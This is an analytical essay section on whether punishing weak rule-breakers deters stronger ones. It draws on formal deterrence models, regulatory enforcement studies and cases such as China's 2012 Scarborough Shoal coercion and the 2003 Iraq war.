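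Treisman built this effect into a reputation model with four parameters. A sender faces two challengers in turn. A challenger that complies gives the sender *t*, the stakes. Each side loses *k* in a fight. The sender is resolute with probability *p*. A resolute sender also takes *t* if it fights, while an irresolute one takes nothing. (Treisman calls the two kinds strong and weak.) The last parameter, *a*, measures how much a fight weakens the sender. After one fight, a resolute sender can take only *t*/*a* from the second challenger.

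His first three propositions give the range of stakes over which each policy can work. The figures on the right assume a fighting cost of 10, an 80% chance that the sender is resolute, and *a* = 1.5.

| Policy | Condition | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always fight the first challenger, when fighting does not weaken the sender | *k* ≤ *t* ≤ *kp*/(1 − *p*) | 10 to 40 |
| Always fight the first challenger, when fighting does weaken it | *ak* ≤ *t* ≤ *akp*/(*a* − *p*) | 15 to about 17 |
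| Appease the first challenger to deter the second | *k* ≤ *t* ≤ the smaller of 2*ak* and *kp*/(1 − *p*) | 10 to 30 |

Suppose the stakes are 12. If a resolute sender fights the first challenger, it can take only 8 from the second and would lose 10 by fighting. It therefore wouldn't fight, and the second challenger knows this. If the sender appeases the first challenger instead, it can still take 12 from the second. The second challenger then faces an 80% chance of losing 22, an expected loss of 17.6, so it prefers to give up 12. An irresolute sender can also appease the first challenger without damaging its reputation. If *a* is more than twice *p*, consistent fighting cannot deter the second challenger at any stakes.

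In a further version, the sender sets its own demands and each side has its own losses from fighting. Appeasement can then work even when the sender's losses would be too high to make fighting for reputation workable. The case for appeasing the first challenger is stronger when the next one is more warlike, since even a resolute sender should save its strength. Treisman also shows that a sender can demand less of a state that loses little by fighting. A sender may therefore go easy on a powerful state when it writes the rule, before any violation occurs.

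Treisman concludes that when a state appeases a challenger because fighting would bring heavy losses, observers learn nothing about whether it will fight when the losses would be lower, since even highly resolved states would appease in the first case. For example, if the United States gave way to a nuclear-armed North Korea, this would not show that it lacked the resolve to fight states without nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that if resolve varied continuously, the appeaser would lose a little reputation.

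In the three-target example, where resolve is continuous, sparing the major power does little damage to a sender's credibility with weak states. It reveals that the sender's resolve is below 60, which lowers the chance that it would punish a weak violator from 95% to 55/60, or about 92%. Weak states therefore still have good reason to comply. By the same logic, it is hard for a sender to convince strong states of its resolve by punishing weak ones.

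### Britain and Spain

Treisman offers two historical cases, which he says show the argument's relevance but do not test it. The first is Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland intervened in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana and threatened to resist any British occupation of the disputed land. Britain agreed to arbitration. It later accepted America's right to build a canal across Central America and more or less accepted the American position on Alaska's border with Canada.

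Britain had little at stake in Venezuela, and a transatlantic war would have been very damaging. Britain was also worried about France and Russia, and from 1899 the Boer War tied up as many as 300,000 of its troops. When a French expedition confronted the British at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy prepared for war and France backed down, even though by the usual chain-store logic the retreat over Venezuela should have encouraged Britain's other rivals.

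This fits Treisman's argument, although only the Venezuelan concession clearly came before Fashoda. The French could also see the British fleet mobilizing, so they didn't have to infer Britain's resolve from what it had done in South America.

Early in the seventeenth century the Duke of Lerma, chief minister to Philip III of Spain, made peace with England, a truce with the Dutch and a marriage alliance with France. But his successors thought Spain had to fight to keep its prestige. In 1625 the president of the Council of Finance wrote that "the lack of money is serious, but it is more important to preserve reputation."

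Spain sent troops to help put down rebels in Bohemia, but the Dutch refused to extend the truce when it ran out in 1621. Spain then intervened in a succession dispute in Mantua, in northern Italy, and had to cut its spending on the army in the Netherlands from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628 and occupied part of Brazil in 1630. In 1640 Catalonia and Portugal rebelled.

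The Dutch had little reason to doubt that Spain was willing to fight, but they could see that it was running out of money and men. Spain's displays of resolve in war were one cause of its decline, along with plague, drought and economic depression.

### Are cheap threats too cheap to believe?

The United States since the Cold War is a more recent example of a powerful state that can punish weak ones with little sacrifice. Pfundstein argues in her doctoral dissertation, *Credibility is Not Enough* (later the book *Cheap Threats*), that weak states so often defy the United States for this reason. Volunteer soldiers, private contractors, air power, drones, allied contributions and borrowed money have all made it easier for the United States to use force. In her formal model, a superpower that badly wants to win and one that doesn't will often act the same way early in a crisis, because both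 are willing to issue a threat and start bombing. The target therefore can't tell whether the superpower would go on to use decisive force.

*It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart* (Pfundstein Chamberlain, 2016) covers the international crises that involved the United States from 1945 to 2007. It reports that when Washington made an explicit threat to get a state to change what it was already doing, it carried out the threat whenever the state refused. Yet targets gave in to 55% of these threats during the Cold War and only 25% afterwards. If following through were enough to build a useful reputation, the rate should have risen, or at least held steady.

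Saddam Hussein had seen American resolve in the 1991 Gulf War, but American threats alone still couldn't get him to admit weapons inspectors in the 1990s. Captured recordings and later interrogations indicate that in 2003 he expected an attack but wrongly doubted that Washington would do what was necessary to overthrow him. Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, also resisted in 2011, although the United States had bombed his country in 1986.

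The follow-up article *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) splits resolve into the willingness to start military action, to bear its costs as it goes on, and to inflict violence. A state can be very willing to start military action but have little willingness to bear its costs or inflict violence. The three-target example is a crude version of this, since a sender with a resolve of 10 always punishes the weak violator and never the major one.

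Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, finds the argument interesting but doubts the evidence. The two success rates come from just 19 threats, 11 during the Cold War and 8 after it. A gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in five (*p* = 0.198). He also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- The United States supposedly made a secret nuclear threat to China in 1953 to end the Korean War. There is no evidence that the threat reached Beijing, or that it won anything China had not already conceded.
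- American warships moved into the Mediterranean in 1970 while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Their purpose was to deter the Soviet Union, and Jordanian resistance and mechanical breakdowns stopped the tanks.
- North Vietnam signed a peace agreement after American bombing in December 1972, but it had accepted nearly the same terms three months earlier.

If these three count as failures, the Cold War rate drops to 27% and the decline disappears. Sechser accepts that the cases are ambiguous, but with so few cases, that ambiguity alone weakens the evidence for a decline. There is also a selection problem, because states that took America's record seriously may have complied before Washington threatened them, which would leave the most stubborn ones in the data.

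Sechser also objects to the theory itself. If force is cheap for the United States, why would anybody doubt that it will use it? His answer is that air strikes are cheap but long ground wars are not, and everybody knows this. President Obama announced in 2011 that he would not send ground troops to Libya. On Sechser's account, the signal to Qaddafi was clear rather than ambiguous, and he understood it correctly, because America's cautious way of fighting reveals too much about its limits.

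Sechser and Pfundstein Chamberlain disagree about whether the target is uncertain about American resolve or fairly sure that it is low. Neither view gives a government much reason to expect that a strike that demands little of it will make its threats of more demanding action more believable. Sechser's view seems more plausible for Libya, where the limits on American action were public. Pfundstein Chamberlain's fits Iraq in 2003 better, because Saddam misjudged how far Washington would go.

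Sechser's point matters especially when observers can see which violators the sender spares. Suppose the weak and the middling violator break the same rule in the same month, and the sender punishes only the weak one. The major power can now place the sender's resolve between 5 and 40, so it knows it is safe despite the weak violator's punishment. Such selective punishment can deter other weak states while showing strong states that they are exempt.

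### When a small act tells observers more

The best reply to this argument is that resolve may be more of a general trait than the example allows. The example spreads resolve evenly from 0 to 100, so many senders would accept a small loss to enforce a rule but not a large one. Perhaps few senders are like this in practice, and most governments either take a rule seriously or hardly care about it.

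Suppose 40% of senders would punish anybody, and the other 60% have a resolve between 0 and 5. If nobody bluffs, only the first group would punish the weak violator, so seeing that punishment would raise the major power's estimate that the sender would punish anybody from 40% to 100%. A small punishment can be very informative if most senders who would not carry out a large one would not carry out the small one either.

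But a sender that hardly cares can also use a small punishment to bluff. If deterrence is still worth 20, four in nine of these senders will do so, which brings the estimate back down to 60%. The major power then holds back only one time in nine. As long as it starts out unconvinced, no other mix of senders would raise this above one time in four. If it held back more often than that, even a sender with no resolve would accept a cost of 5 for the chance of gaining 20. Every sender would then punish, and observers would learn nothing from it. A small act is therefore most convincing when observers don't think the sender did it to impress them.

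Observers also learn more from a cheap punishment when the sender is unfamiliar. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a new treaty body will never punish anybody, and that otherwise its resolve could be anything from 0 to 100. The major power initially sees only a 20% chance that the body would carry out a costly punishment. One cheap punishment shows that the body does act, which raises the estimate to 42%. A second leaves the estimate unchanged, still well short of 60%.

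Finally, observers may not know what a punishment cost. Punishing a target that looks unimportant may be costly because the target buys from a politically powerful exporter or has friends in the sender's cabinet. If the major power thinks a punishment was equally likely to have cost the sender 5 or 40, its estimate rises to about 52%. To reach 60%, it would have to be at least 81% sure that the cost was 40. A sender might be able to convince it of this if the costs were mostly political and hidden, but would struggle if they were mostly lost trade, because any major power can look up how much the two countries buy from each other.

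## Can an example deter without proving resolve?

A major power may learn little about the sender's resolve from seeing it punish a weak violator, but it may have other doubts. It may not know whether the sender can detect violations, whether the sender's officials can handle several cases at once, whether its legal arguments would hold up, or exactly what the rule forbids. The best argument for starting with weak violators is that an easy case can reduce any of these doubts, even if nobody takes it as evidence of resolve.

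### Showing that the sender can detect and act

A new treaty body may have inspectors who have never caught anybody and members who have never agreed on a penalty. A state that wants to break the rule can hope that nobody will notice, or that the members will argue until they drop the matter. If the body catches a minor violator and its members cut off trade with that state a month later, both outcomes look less likely.

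The deterrent effect may not last. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, start from the observation that offending falls for a while after the authorities publicize a success. Their model includes the cost of starting to enforce a rule, such as hiring specialists, doing research and coordinating staff. An agency that has just caught somebody has evidently already paid that cost, so potential offenders have reason to be careful until they think the agency has moved on.

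Some capacities, such as America's ability to freeze bank accounts, were never in doubt. Others don't carry over from small states to large ones. A sender that finds a breach in a small state open to foreign inspectors has not shown that it could find one in a large, closed state with good counterintelligence.

### Deterring a crowd with one punishment

Enforcers can rarely punish everybody, so offenders, "like prey animals, find safety in numbers" (Kleiman 2005, *When Brute Force Fails*). When more people break a rule, each is less likely to be punished, which encourages still more to break it. The same teacher with the same children can end up with an orderly or a riotous classroom, depending on how the first week goes. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty 2009) also finds that several stable crime rates are possible when the authorities must fix their resources in advance.

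*The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), by Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, works out how to escape the bad outcome. Kleiman gave a two-person version in a 2009 Volokh Conspiracy post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. Al and Bob each face a rule that costs $10 to obey and carries a $15 penalty for breaking it. Al chooses first, and Bob sees what he does. The enforcer can punish only one of them per round.

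If only one breaks the rule, he pays $15 for certain, so he would do better to comply. If both break it, each has a 50% chance of paying, so his expected loss is $7.50, which is less than $10. Al knows that if he violates, Bob will too. So both violate, and the enforcer punishes one of them every round.

The enforcer could fix this by doubling its capacity, or it could announce that if both violate, it will punish Al. Al is then certain to be punished if he violates, so he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he complies too. The enforcer punishes nobody and needs no extra resources. In principle, this works for a list of priorities of any length, because nobody wants to be the first violator on it.

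Kleiman and Kilmer also simulated larger groups. samil's *Crime - punishment simulator*, a program based on Kleiman's later book, reproduces the rules for a probation officer who can punish at most eight clients a week. Clients become more likely to violate each time they get away with it and less likely each time the officer punishes them. Suppose 40 clients violate in one week. If the officer picks eight at random, each has a 20% chance of punishment, and the 32 who go unpunished become more likely to violate again. If she instead concentrates on the same eight, each of them is certain to be punished for violating. As they stop violating, she can use the freed punishments on other clients. Kleiman calls this dynamic concentration. A temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect for the same reason, if it is large enough to tip the group into compliance.

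The people on the list have to know they are on it. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a review of policing programmes, describes how the authorities warn likely offenders explicitly and in person. Kleiman cites a probation programme called HOPE and a drug crackdown in High Point as evidence that the method is feasible.

Jehiel and Leduc (2024), in *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions*, study a harder case, in which potential violators benefit from one another's violations. Their main example is a lobby that wants to stop politicians from endorsing a policy. Each politician gets a chance to endorse it at a random time, and doing so is worthwhile only if enough others do. The lobby can punish only one of them.

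If the lobby reacts so quickly that it will usually punish the first speaker before a second comes forward, nobody wants to go first, so nobody speaks. If it can also commit publicly to punishing politicians in the order they spoke, it only has to be likely to act reasonably soon, even if it is no faster than they are. Jehiel and Leduc compare the first result to "broken windows" policing, in which a quick response to a minor crime shows criminals how quickly the police react. That is a reason to start with a weak violator, since punishing one could demonstrate the sender's speed.

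Committing to an order helps only if the lobby can see who spoke first; otherwise it must again rely on its speed. Both results also require the politicians to speak at different times. If they all speak at once, the lobby can be sure of deterring them only if it is able to punish a large share of them. For example, if joining a unanimous group is worth half as much to a politician as the punishment costs, that share is more than half. A treaty body that learns of several breaches from a single leak would be in a similar position.

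Kleiman's two-person list works no matter who is at the top, so a sender may as well start with the state it can punish most easily. Lemos and Stein (2010) propose starting with the most serious violations instead. Violators then scale back to avoid standing out, and the enforcer can turn to whichever violations are now the most serious. This order seems better when a few large breaches do most of the harm, but a sender afraid of major violators wants to avoid it.

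### Winning an easy case first

An early win can make a later case easier to bring. The clearest model of this comes from patent law, where some firms hold patents only to demand licence fees from companies that use the technology. These firms, which critics call patent trolls, often threaten to sue over sums too small to justify the legal costs, so it is puzzling that anyone takes the threats seriously.

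Choi and Gerlach (2015), in *A Model of Patent Trolls*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a reputation for toughness. Suppose a patent holder has a one-in-four chance of winning a suit, would collect 10 if it won, and would pay 4 in legal costs. On average, suing would lose 1.5 (2.5 − 4), so the target can ignore the threat. Now add a second firm that uses the same technology, so a court that ruled against the first firm would also rule against the second. A win against the first would now bring in 10 from each firm, so suing it would gain 1 on average (5 − 4), and the threat is credible.

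In the model, the first firm then pays for a licence to avoid going to court. This leaves no ruling, so the second firm can go on ignoring the patent holder. A weak violator that gives in quickly could likewise leave the sender without a precedent.

The cases also have to be similar. Choi and Gerlach measure similarity on a scale from 0, where one result gives no information about the other, to 1, where both cases must come out the same way. With the numbers above, suing the first firm pays only if the similarity is at least about 0.47.

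And the patent holder may lose the first suit. Suppose a small firm would pay 20 and a large one 40, the odds and legal costs are as before, and the similarity is 0.8. The suit against the small firm is worth 1 by itself. But losing it would cut the chance of beating the large firm from 25% to 5%, too low to justify suing. With that risk included, suing the small firm first lowers the expected gain from the large one by 1.5, which is more than the 1 it brings in, so the patent holder should leave the small firm alone. A sender with a decent case against a major violator might have the same reason not to test the law on a minor one.

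When the patent holder can choose the order of its targets, starting with the smaller firm is best only if neither firm is worth suing by itself and even a win over the large firm would not make the small one worth suing. If a win over either would make the other worth suing, the patent holder should threaten the large firm first, if that threat is credible, because only the first target pays.

### Settling what the rule forbids

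A first case can also clear up an ambiguous rule. Suppose a coalition bans the export of advanced machine tools, but nobody is sure whether an older model counts as advanced. When the coalition penalizes a small exporter for selling that model, other exporters learn that the ban covers it. Large exporters that had misread the rule can then stop selling the model, and any that were pretending to misread it can no longer claim confusion.

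A clearer rule does not deter a government that understood the rule all along and broke it anyway. It may even help such a government by showing how far it can go without a penalty. The government can also reject the ruling if the small exporter couldn't afford to argue its side properly, or claim that its own machines are different from the exporter's.

### Evidence from mills and workplaces

Domestic regulators often punish firms, so economists can measure how other firms react. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported their own discharges every month and recorded 423 violations. Regulators imposed 24 fines, ranging from $500 to $600,000 and averaging $48,000.

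Shimshack and Ward estimated that one additional fine cut the chance of a violation by about 64% across all the mills in the state over the following year. The fined mill improved barely more than the other mills. In the second year the estimated reduction was about 27% and no longer statistically significant. The 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect. Making a fine 10% larger reduced violations by only about 1%.

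These results are striking, but they come from just 24 fines, which regulators didn't impose at random. A state that had started to fine mills may also have been getting stricter in other ways. Shimshack and Ward controlled for inspections and for lasting differences between mills, and a simple comparison of years with and without a recent fine gave a similar figure, 62%. Neither check rules out the possibility that other changes in enforcement contributed to the effect.

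The mills had already reported the violations themselves, so the fines probably didn't work by demonstrating detection. But a mill couldn't know whether the regulator would act on the violations. Shimshack and Ward conclude that a fine raised the regulator's reputation with every mill in the state. This looks like evidence for a reputation for resolve, in a setting where a regulator willing to fine one mill was probably willing to fine the next.

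In *Enforcement and over-compliance*, the same economists found that many plants already below their legal limits cut pollution further when regulators fined another plant. That counts against the worry that punishing one violator only teaches others how close to the limit they can go.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) has a stronger research design. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about violators whose penalties exceeded an unannounced cutoff, usually $40,000. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff should have been much alike, except that those above it were far more likely to appear in the local paper. So any later difference in how neighbouring workplaces behaved was probably due to the publicity.

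One press release led to as much improvement at other workplaces as 210 additional inspections. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) estimated that violations fell by 73% among workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Johnson's 2022 slides report effects up to 50 kilometres away, where workplaces improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one.

In his draft, Johnson concludes that the press releases worked because managers were afraid of what their own workers would do with such publicity. The releases could also have made the rules clearer. One, about a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, listed missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring, and the manager of a nearby plant could have used it as a checklist. But Johnson found no improvement where labour unions were weak, and managers there should have responded too if they had mainly been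 learning what OSHA prohibited or that it was serious about enforcement. A government has no close equivalent of a workforce that might quit, although its voters and trading partners may sometimes put similar pressure on it.

Neither set of results shows whether a large firm takes notice when a regulator punishes a small one. The Environmental Protection Agency classed every mill in the pollution study as major, and Johnson's main comparisons are by distance, industry and union strength. The closest evidence compares firms by how often they offend. *Costly Sanctions and the Treatment of Frequent Violators in Regulatory Settings* (Shimshack and Ward 2019) finds that an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at firms that rarely offend. The main reason is that regulators seldom have to carry out their threats against such firms, so they avoid much of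 the trouble that sanctions bring from communities, industry and politicians. A sender could cite this to justify concentrating on states that are likely to comply, but those are not always the weak ones, and the finding doesn't show whether the sanction deters anyone else.

### When one violator costs far more to punish

In most of these settings, the enforcer loses about as much by punishing one member of the group as another. Jehiel and Leduc's lobby gains the same from punishing any politician who speaks, and Choi and Gerlach's patent holder pays the same legal costs whether it sues a large firm or a small one. A sender's position is different if it would lose twelve times as much by punishing a major power as by punishing a weak violator.

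Demonstrating capacity still helps, but only up to a point. In the three-target example, the major power complied only if it thought punishment at least 60% likely, and a punishment that was easy for the sender raised its estimate to just 42%, assuming the sender would notice every violation. If the major power had expected to escape detection half the time, its estimate would have been 21%. Evidence that the sender catches nine violations in ten would raise this to 38%, but even perfect detection would not raise it above 42%.

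A precedent makes the next case easier to prepare and argue, but it does not replace lost exports. In that example, an easy win would deter the major power only if it reduced the sender's loss from punishing that power from 60 to 43. That is plausible if most of the loss comes from disputes among allies over evidence and procedure, but much less so if it comes from trade or retaliation.

Punishing a weak violator can clarify what a rule means, and this effect carries over best to major powers because the rule's meaning doesn't depend on who broke it. Clarity is useful with a major power that would rather comply, or that cares about having an excuse for a violation.

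Concentration can fail to deter violations if the sender won't punish everybody on its list. Let Al be a weak state and Bob a major power that the sender will never punish. With Al at the top of the list, Al complies and Bob violates. The sender still has a punishment available but is unwilling to use it on Bob. Putting Bob at the top is worse, because Bob still violates and, if the sender sticks to its order, Al can also violate without being punished.

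Jehiel and Leduc's lobby faces a related problem when some politicians don't fear punishment. If it can tell who they are, it can ignore them and save its resources for the others. If it can't, then to stay credible it has to punish everyone who speaks, and it eventually runs out of resources. A coalition could similarly leave a major power out of its threats and still deter the weak states, but this would effectively exempt the major power.

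Keeping weak states compliant can still put pressure on a major power in two situations. The first is when the sender is willing to punish the major power but can't punish everybody. Suppose it will accept total losses of 60 in a year, and would lose 55 by punishing the major power and 5 by punishing each of four weak violators. After punishing all four, it will accept only 40 more, which is less than the 55 needed to punish the major power. If a priority list keeps the four compliant, the sender still has the full 60, and the major power has to take the threat seriously.

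The second is when the major power needs accomplices. A state that wants to evade an export ban may need smaller countries to buy from or ship through. If they are too frightened to help, the major power gains less from breaking the rule. In the three-target example, it stood to gain 30 from an unpunished violation. If losing its accomplices reduced that to about 14, even a 42% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it, although its opinion of the sender's resolve wouldn't have changed.

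How punishing weak violators affects a major power depends on the rule. Under a limit on weapons, a state may gain the most by cheating while everybody else complies, so forcing weak states to comply could make violation more attractive to the major power.

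## Do powerful states pick weak targets for the sake of reputation, and at what cost?

A powerful state may punish a weak violator to frighten a strong one, or simply because it loses little by doing so. Both explanations predict the same target, so the punishing state's losses can't show which is right. Studying the punishment's audience is a better way to tell them apart.

Suppose two small countries commit the same breach, and the sender would lose 5 by punishing either. The first does it in front of foreign cameras while three neighbours consider doing the same, and the second does it quietly in a region where nobody could follow its example. A sender that wants a reputation for resolve will punish the first and may ignore the second, while one that enforces its rules wherever it loses little by doing so will treat them alike. A sender that cares about reputation should also accept losses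 larger than the dispute itself is worth, and its officials should mention the onlookers in private discussions. Their public statements are weaker evidence, since any government would rather say it was setting an example than admit it had picked on a small country.

Even good evidence that a sender cares about onlookers leaves open which ones. At Melos they were restless islanders, not Sparta.

### China and its neighbours

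The most detailed study of these motives is Zhang's 2019 article *Cautious Bully*, which covers China's disputes in the South China Sea from 1990 to 2015. China claims every island and reef there, and Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam each claim some of them. Zhang defines coercion as threatening or harming another state to make it change its behaviour. Its tools include cancelled summits, economic sanctions, military force short of war, and "grey-zone" coercion, in which civilian agencies use physical violence, for example by ramming foreign vessels with coastguard ships.

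Her cost-balancing theory has three main parts. The first is the need to establish a reputation for resolve, which is high when a government fears that others will take inaction for weakness. The second is the economic cost, which depends on how much the government relies on the target for markets or supplies. The third is the risk of geopolitical backlash, in which the target arms itself or turns to a powerful ally. China coerces when the need is high and the economic cost is low. If both are high, it coerces only over the most important issues, such as Taiwan. The risk of backlash mainly affects the choice of tools, since a government worried about backlash avoids using its armed forces.

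Zhang rates each factor as either high or low because she thinks busy leaders simplify their decisions this way. To measure the need for a reputation, she counted how often other claimants challenged China, for example by seizing a reef or signing an oil contract, and how much the foreign press wrote about it. She read 11,621 reports from Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press and Reuters, and excluded those about Chinese coercion itself so that coverage of a punishment would not count as a reason for it. She measured economic cost using trade and investment figures and what Chinese officials and analysts said about which side depended on the other.

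| Period | Need for a reputation | Economic cost | Backlash cost | Did China coerce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | High | Low | Low | Yes, sometimes with military force |
| 2000–06 | Low | High | High | No |
| 2007–15 | High | Low | High | Yes, without military force |

This pattern fits the theory and contradicts the common view that China became more aggressive as it grew stronger. China used its navy against its neighbours in the 1990s, when it was weakest. Even at its peak, it responded with coercion to fewer than 40% of challenges.

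But we can't tell from the table which of the two explanations for picking weak targets is right. The economic cost was low whenever the need for a reputation was high, and high whenever that need was low, so a government that cared only about its economy or only about its reputation would have produced the same record. More challenges also meant more violations to punish, so coercion could have risen with them even if China ignored the audience.

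The economic rating for 2000–06 is also debatable. Southeast Asia took a much smaller share of China's exports than the United States or the European Union, both then and later. Zhang still rates the economic cost as high in those years because China wanted a free trade area with its neighbours and had few other prospective partners. She cites interviews and an internal Chinese report from 2002. But the two sides did not complete the negotiations until 2009, two years after China had resumed coercing its neighbours, so her argument depends heavily on her evidence that China had come to think its neighbours needed the deal more than China did.

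### What comparisons between countries add

Malaysia looks like a better test. It claims some of the same waters and explores for oil and gas in them, yet China rarely coerces it. *Chinese Coercion in the South China Sea*, a 2020 policy brief from International Security, explains that Malaysia seldom draws attention to its disputes with China, so China is under less pressure to respond. If this is right, a sender's concern for its reputation gives violators a reason to keep quiet as well as to comply.

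However, Malaysia also differed from the Philippines in other ways. Dylan Loh, a scholar of Chinese diplomacy, reports in his review of Zhang's 2023 book, *China's Gambit*, that coercing Malaysia would have harmed China more, both economically and geopolitically, than coercing the Philippines. China may have spared Malaysia for that reason alone.

The same difficulty comes up in a dispute over Tibet. In 2007 the leaders of Germany and Australia each met the Dalai Lama, the Tibetan spiritual leader. China regards his meetings with foreign leaders as interference, and it imposed economic and diplomatic sanctions on Germany but did nothing to Australia. According to Loh's summary, the book's explanation is that other European governments might have followed Germany's lead, while few countries in the Pacific could follow Australia's. China also wanted Australian natural gas, so the need for a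 reputation and the economic cost again both favored sanctioning Germany and not Australia.

Germany was hardly a weak state, though. If China punished it because of its influence in Europe, then China found a prominent target more attractive because of the audience. A sender that only wanted to keep its losses low would have no reason to prefer a prominent target. This is some evidence for the reputational explanation, but it also suggests that a sender looking for an audience won't always choose the weakest violator.

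American arms sales to Taiwan are closer to the case of a major violator. China did not coerce the United States over a large sale in 1992, because it depended on the American economy and feared the geopolitical consequences. Since 2008 it has imposed only selective sanctions over such sales, while its military pressure on Taiwan has grown. Loh asks whether China pressed Taiwan, the weaker party, partly to coerce the United States indirectly. But China would probably have pressed Taiwan anyway, because the island matters so much to it.

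*Correspondence* (2020) contains comments by Tongfi Kim and Andrew Taffer on Zhang's 2019 article, along with her reply. Loh is broadly persuaded by Zhang's book but doubts that China's decisions are as calculated as it suggests, because rivalry between agencies and distorted information also affect them, and nationalists sometimes demand more than the government wants to do. Zhang accepts that officials often carry out policy for their own reasons, but maintains that the central government decides whether to coerce, and that nationalism changes too slowly to explain why China coerces one neighbour and not another in the same few years.

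### The Scarborough Shoal, 2012

Zhang's best evidence about motives comes from one incident. On 10 April 2012 a Philippine naval ship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at the Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. China had previously used diplomacy to get arrested fishermen released. This time it sent two maritime surveillance ships the same day and four more on 2 May. By 9 May it was keeping Filipino fishermen out of the shoal.

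China also stopped 1,500 containers of Philippine bananas at its ports, saying they had pests. The ban lasted about a month and cost the growers around a billion pesos, or $23 million, by Philippine media estimates. China cancelled senior visits, and the two countries' foreign ministers held no formal meetings from 2013 to 2015.

China had little to lose by targeting the Philippines. A Chinese commerce official said that trade between the two countries made up 30% of all Philippine trade but only 0.89% of China's. Chinese analysts also expected the United States, a treaty ally of the Philippines, to stay out as long as China kept its navy back. The United States gave vague answers about whether the treaty covered the shoal, which suggests that the analysts were right.

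There is good evidence that China was also thinking about onlookers. The Philippines had been publicizing its disputes with China, and released photographs of the detained fishermen next to an armed Filipino sailor before China acted. In February the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had warned that it would be wrong to take China's cooperation for "a sign of weakness". In May its overseas edition wrote of creating a "Scarborough model" that would deter any further transgression. State councillor Dai Bingguo said that China would not stand being bullied, "especially" by small countries like the Philippines, which was much the same complaint the Athenian envoys had made about Melos.

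In interviews, former officials and government analysts told Zhang that backing off would have given the Philippines and Vietnam a green light. Some of them used the proverb about killing the chicken to scare the monkey when asked about China's coercion in the South China Sea more generally. Most of the interviews took place three or four years after the incident, so the interviewees had had time to revise their reasons. But the newspaper's warnings came before China acted, so the concern about looking weak was not invented afterwards.

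In these accounts, most of the states that China wanted to warn were about as powerful as the one it punished. The interviewees mentioned Vietnam and "surrounding countries". One former government analyst said that China was also thinking about Japan, because their dispute over the Senkaku Islands was escalating at about the same time, and a Japanese diplomat agreed. Japan is the only strong state they mentioned as an intended audience. China was careful to avoid a confrontation with the United States, and nobody suggested that it banned bananas to impress Washington.

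China also had a more immediate motive, which was control of the shoal and its fish. It gained that control when the Philippine ships eventually withdrew and its own stayed, and a government that cared nothing for its reputation might have done the same. The banana ban is an odd example of punishing for reputation, because China never admitted that it was a punishment. Zhang notes that China rarely announces its sanctions, perhaps so that it can deny breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Other governments can usually guess that a measure is a punishment, but a state that mainly wanted to be seen punishing would have less reason to hide it.

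Her research explains why China decides to coerce. She says she does not test whether coercion gives China the reputation it wants. Loh describes the book's conclusion on whether coercion changes later behaviour as mixed at best, and whether coercion deterred other challengers is a separate question.

### Governments and separatists

Civil wars offer a larger sample. A government facing one separatist movement often has other regions that might try to leave next, so it has a reason to fight over land hardly worth a war. Barbara Walter, who later ran the Princeton experiment with Dustin Tingley, tested this idea in *Building Reputation* (2006) by examining how governments responded to self-determination movements between 1956 and 2002.

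If governments fight for their reputation, those with many potential challengers should concede less than those with few. Walter tested this by using the number of ethnic groups in a country to estimate how many challengers might come later, and adding up the value of the land they might claim. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a movement when both were high. Her test measures the audience of potential challengers separately from what the current dispute is worth, and the South China Sea record lacks evidence of this kind.

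*SDM*, by Nicholas Sambanis, Micha Germann and Andreas Schädel (2018), retested the reputational theory with better data and found no support for it. The paper compiled a new list of self-determination movements from 1945 to 2012, including many peaceful ones that earlier lists had missed. Those omissions matter because a list that favours violent or prominent groups will tend to leave out the ones that governments quietly satisfied.

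Their failure to replicate Walter's result removes the main statistical support for the claim that governments with more onlookers fight harder. It does not prove that governments ignore their reputations, because the number of ethnic groups is a crude measure of who might rebel. Most groups never seek independence, and countries with many groups also differ from others in wealth and in how they govern. Even Walter's original result showed only that governments resist more when others are watching, not that they choose weak separatists in order to frighten strong ones.

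### Was Iraq a demonstration?

Ahsan Butt's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019) argues that American leaders fought a "performative war", largely meant to show the world what happened to states that defied American power. In his account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made the United States look vulnerable. Defeating the Taliban in Afghanistan was not enough to restore its standing, because nobody thought they were a serious opponent, so American leaders wanted to beat a better-known enemy.

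His argument explains why the government did not stop at Afghanistan, which would have been enough if it had wanted only an easy target. It suggests that a demonstration needs a target weak enough to beat but strong enough for the victory to impress others. It also fits some of what officials wrote at the time. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told President Bush in a memo at the end of September 2001 that the war had to change the world's political map significantly.

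Other motives could also explain the Iraq war. Many American officials believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones, and after the attacks of September 2001 they were much less willing to live with that risk. They were wrong about the weapons, but their fear could still have led to the war. American hostility to Saddam Hussein also predated the attacks, since Congress had made his removal official policy in 1998. An official who spoke of sending a message may only have seen one more advantage in a war he already wanted.

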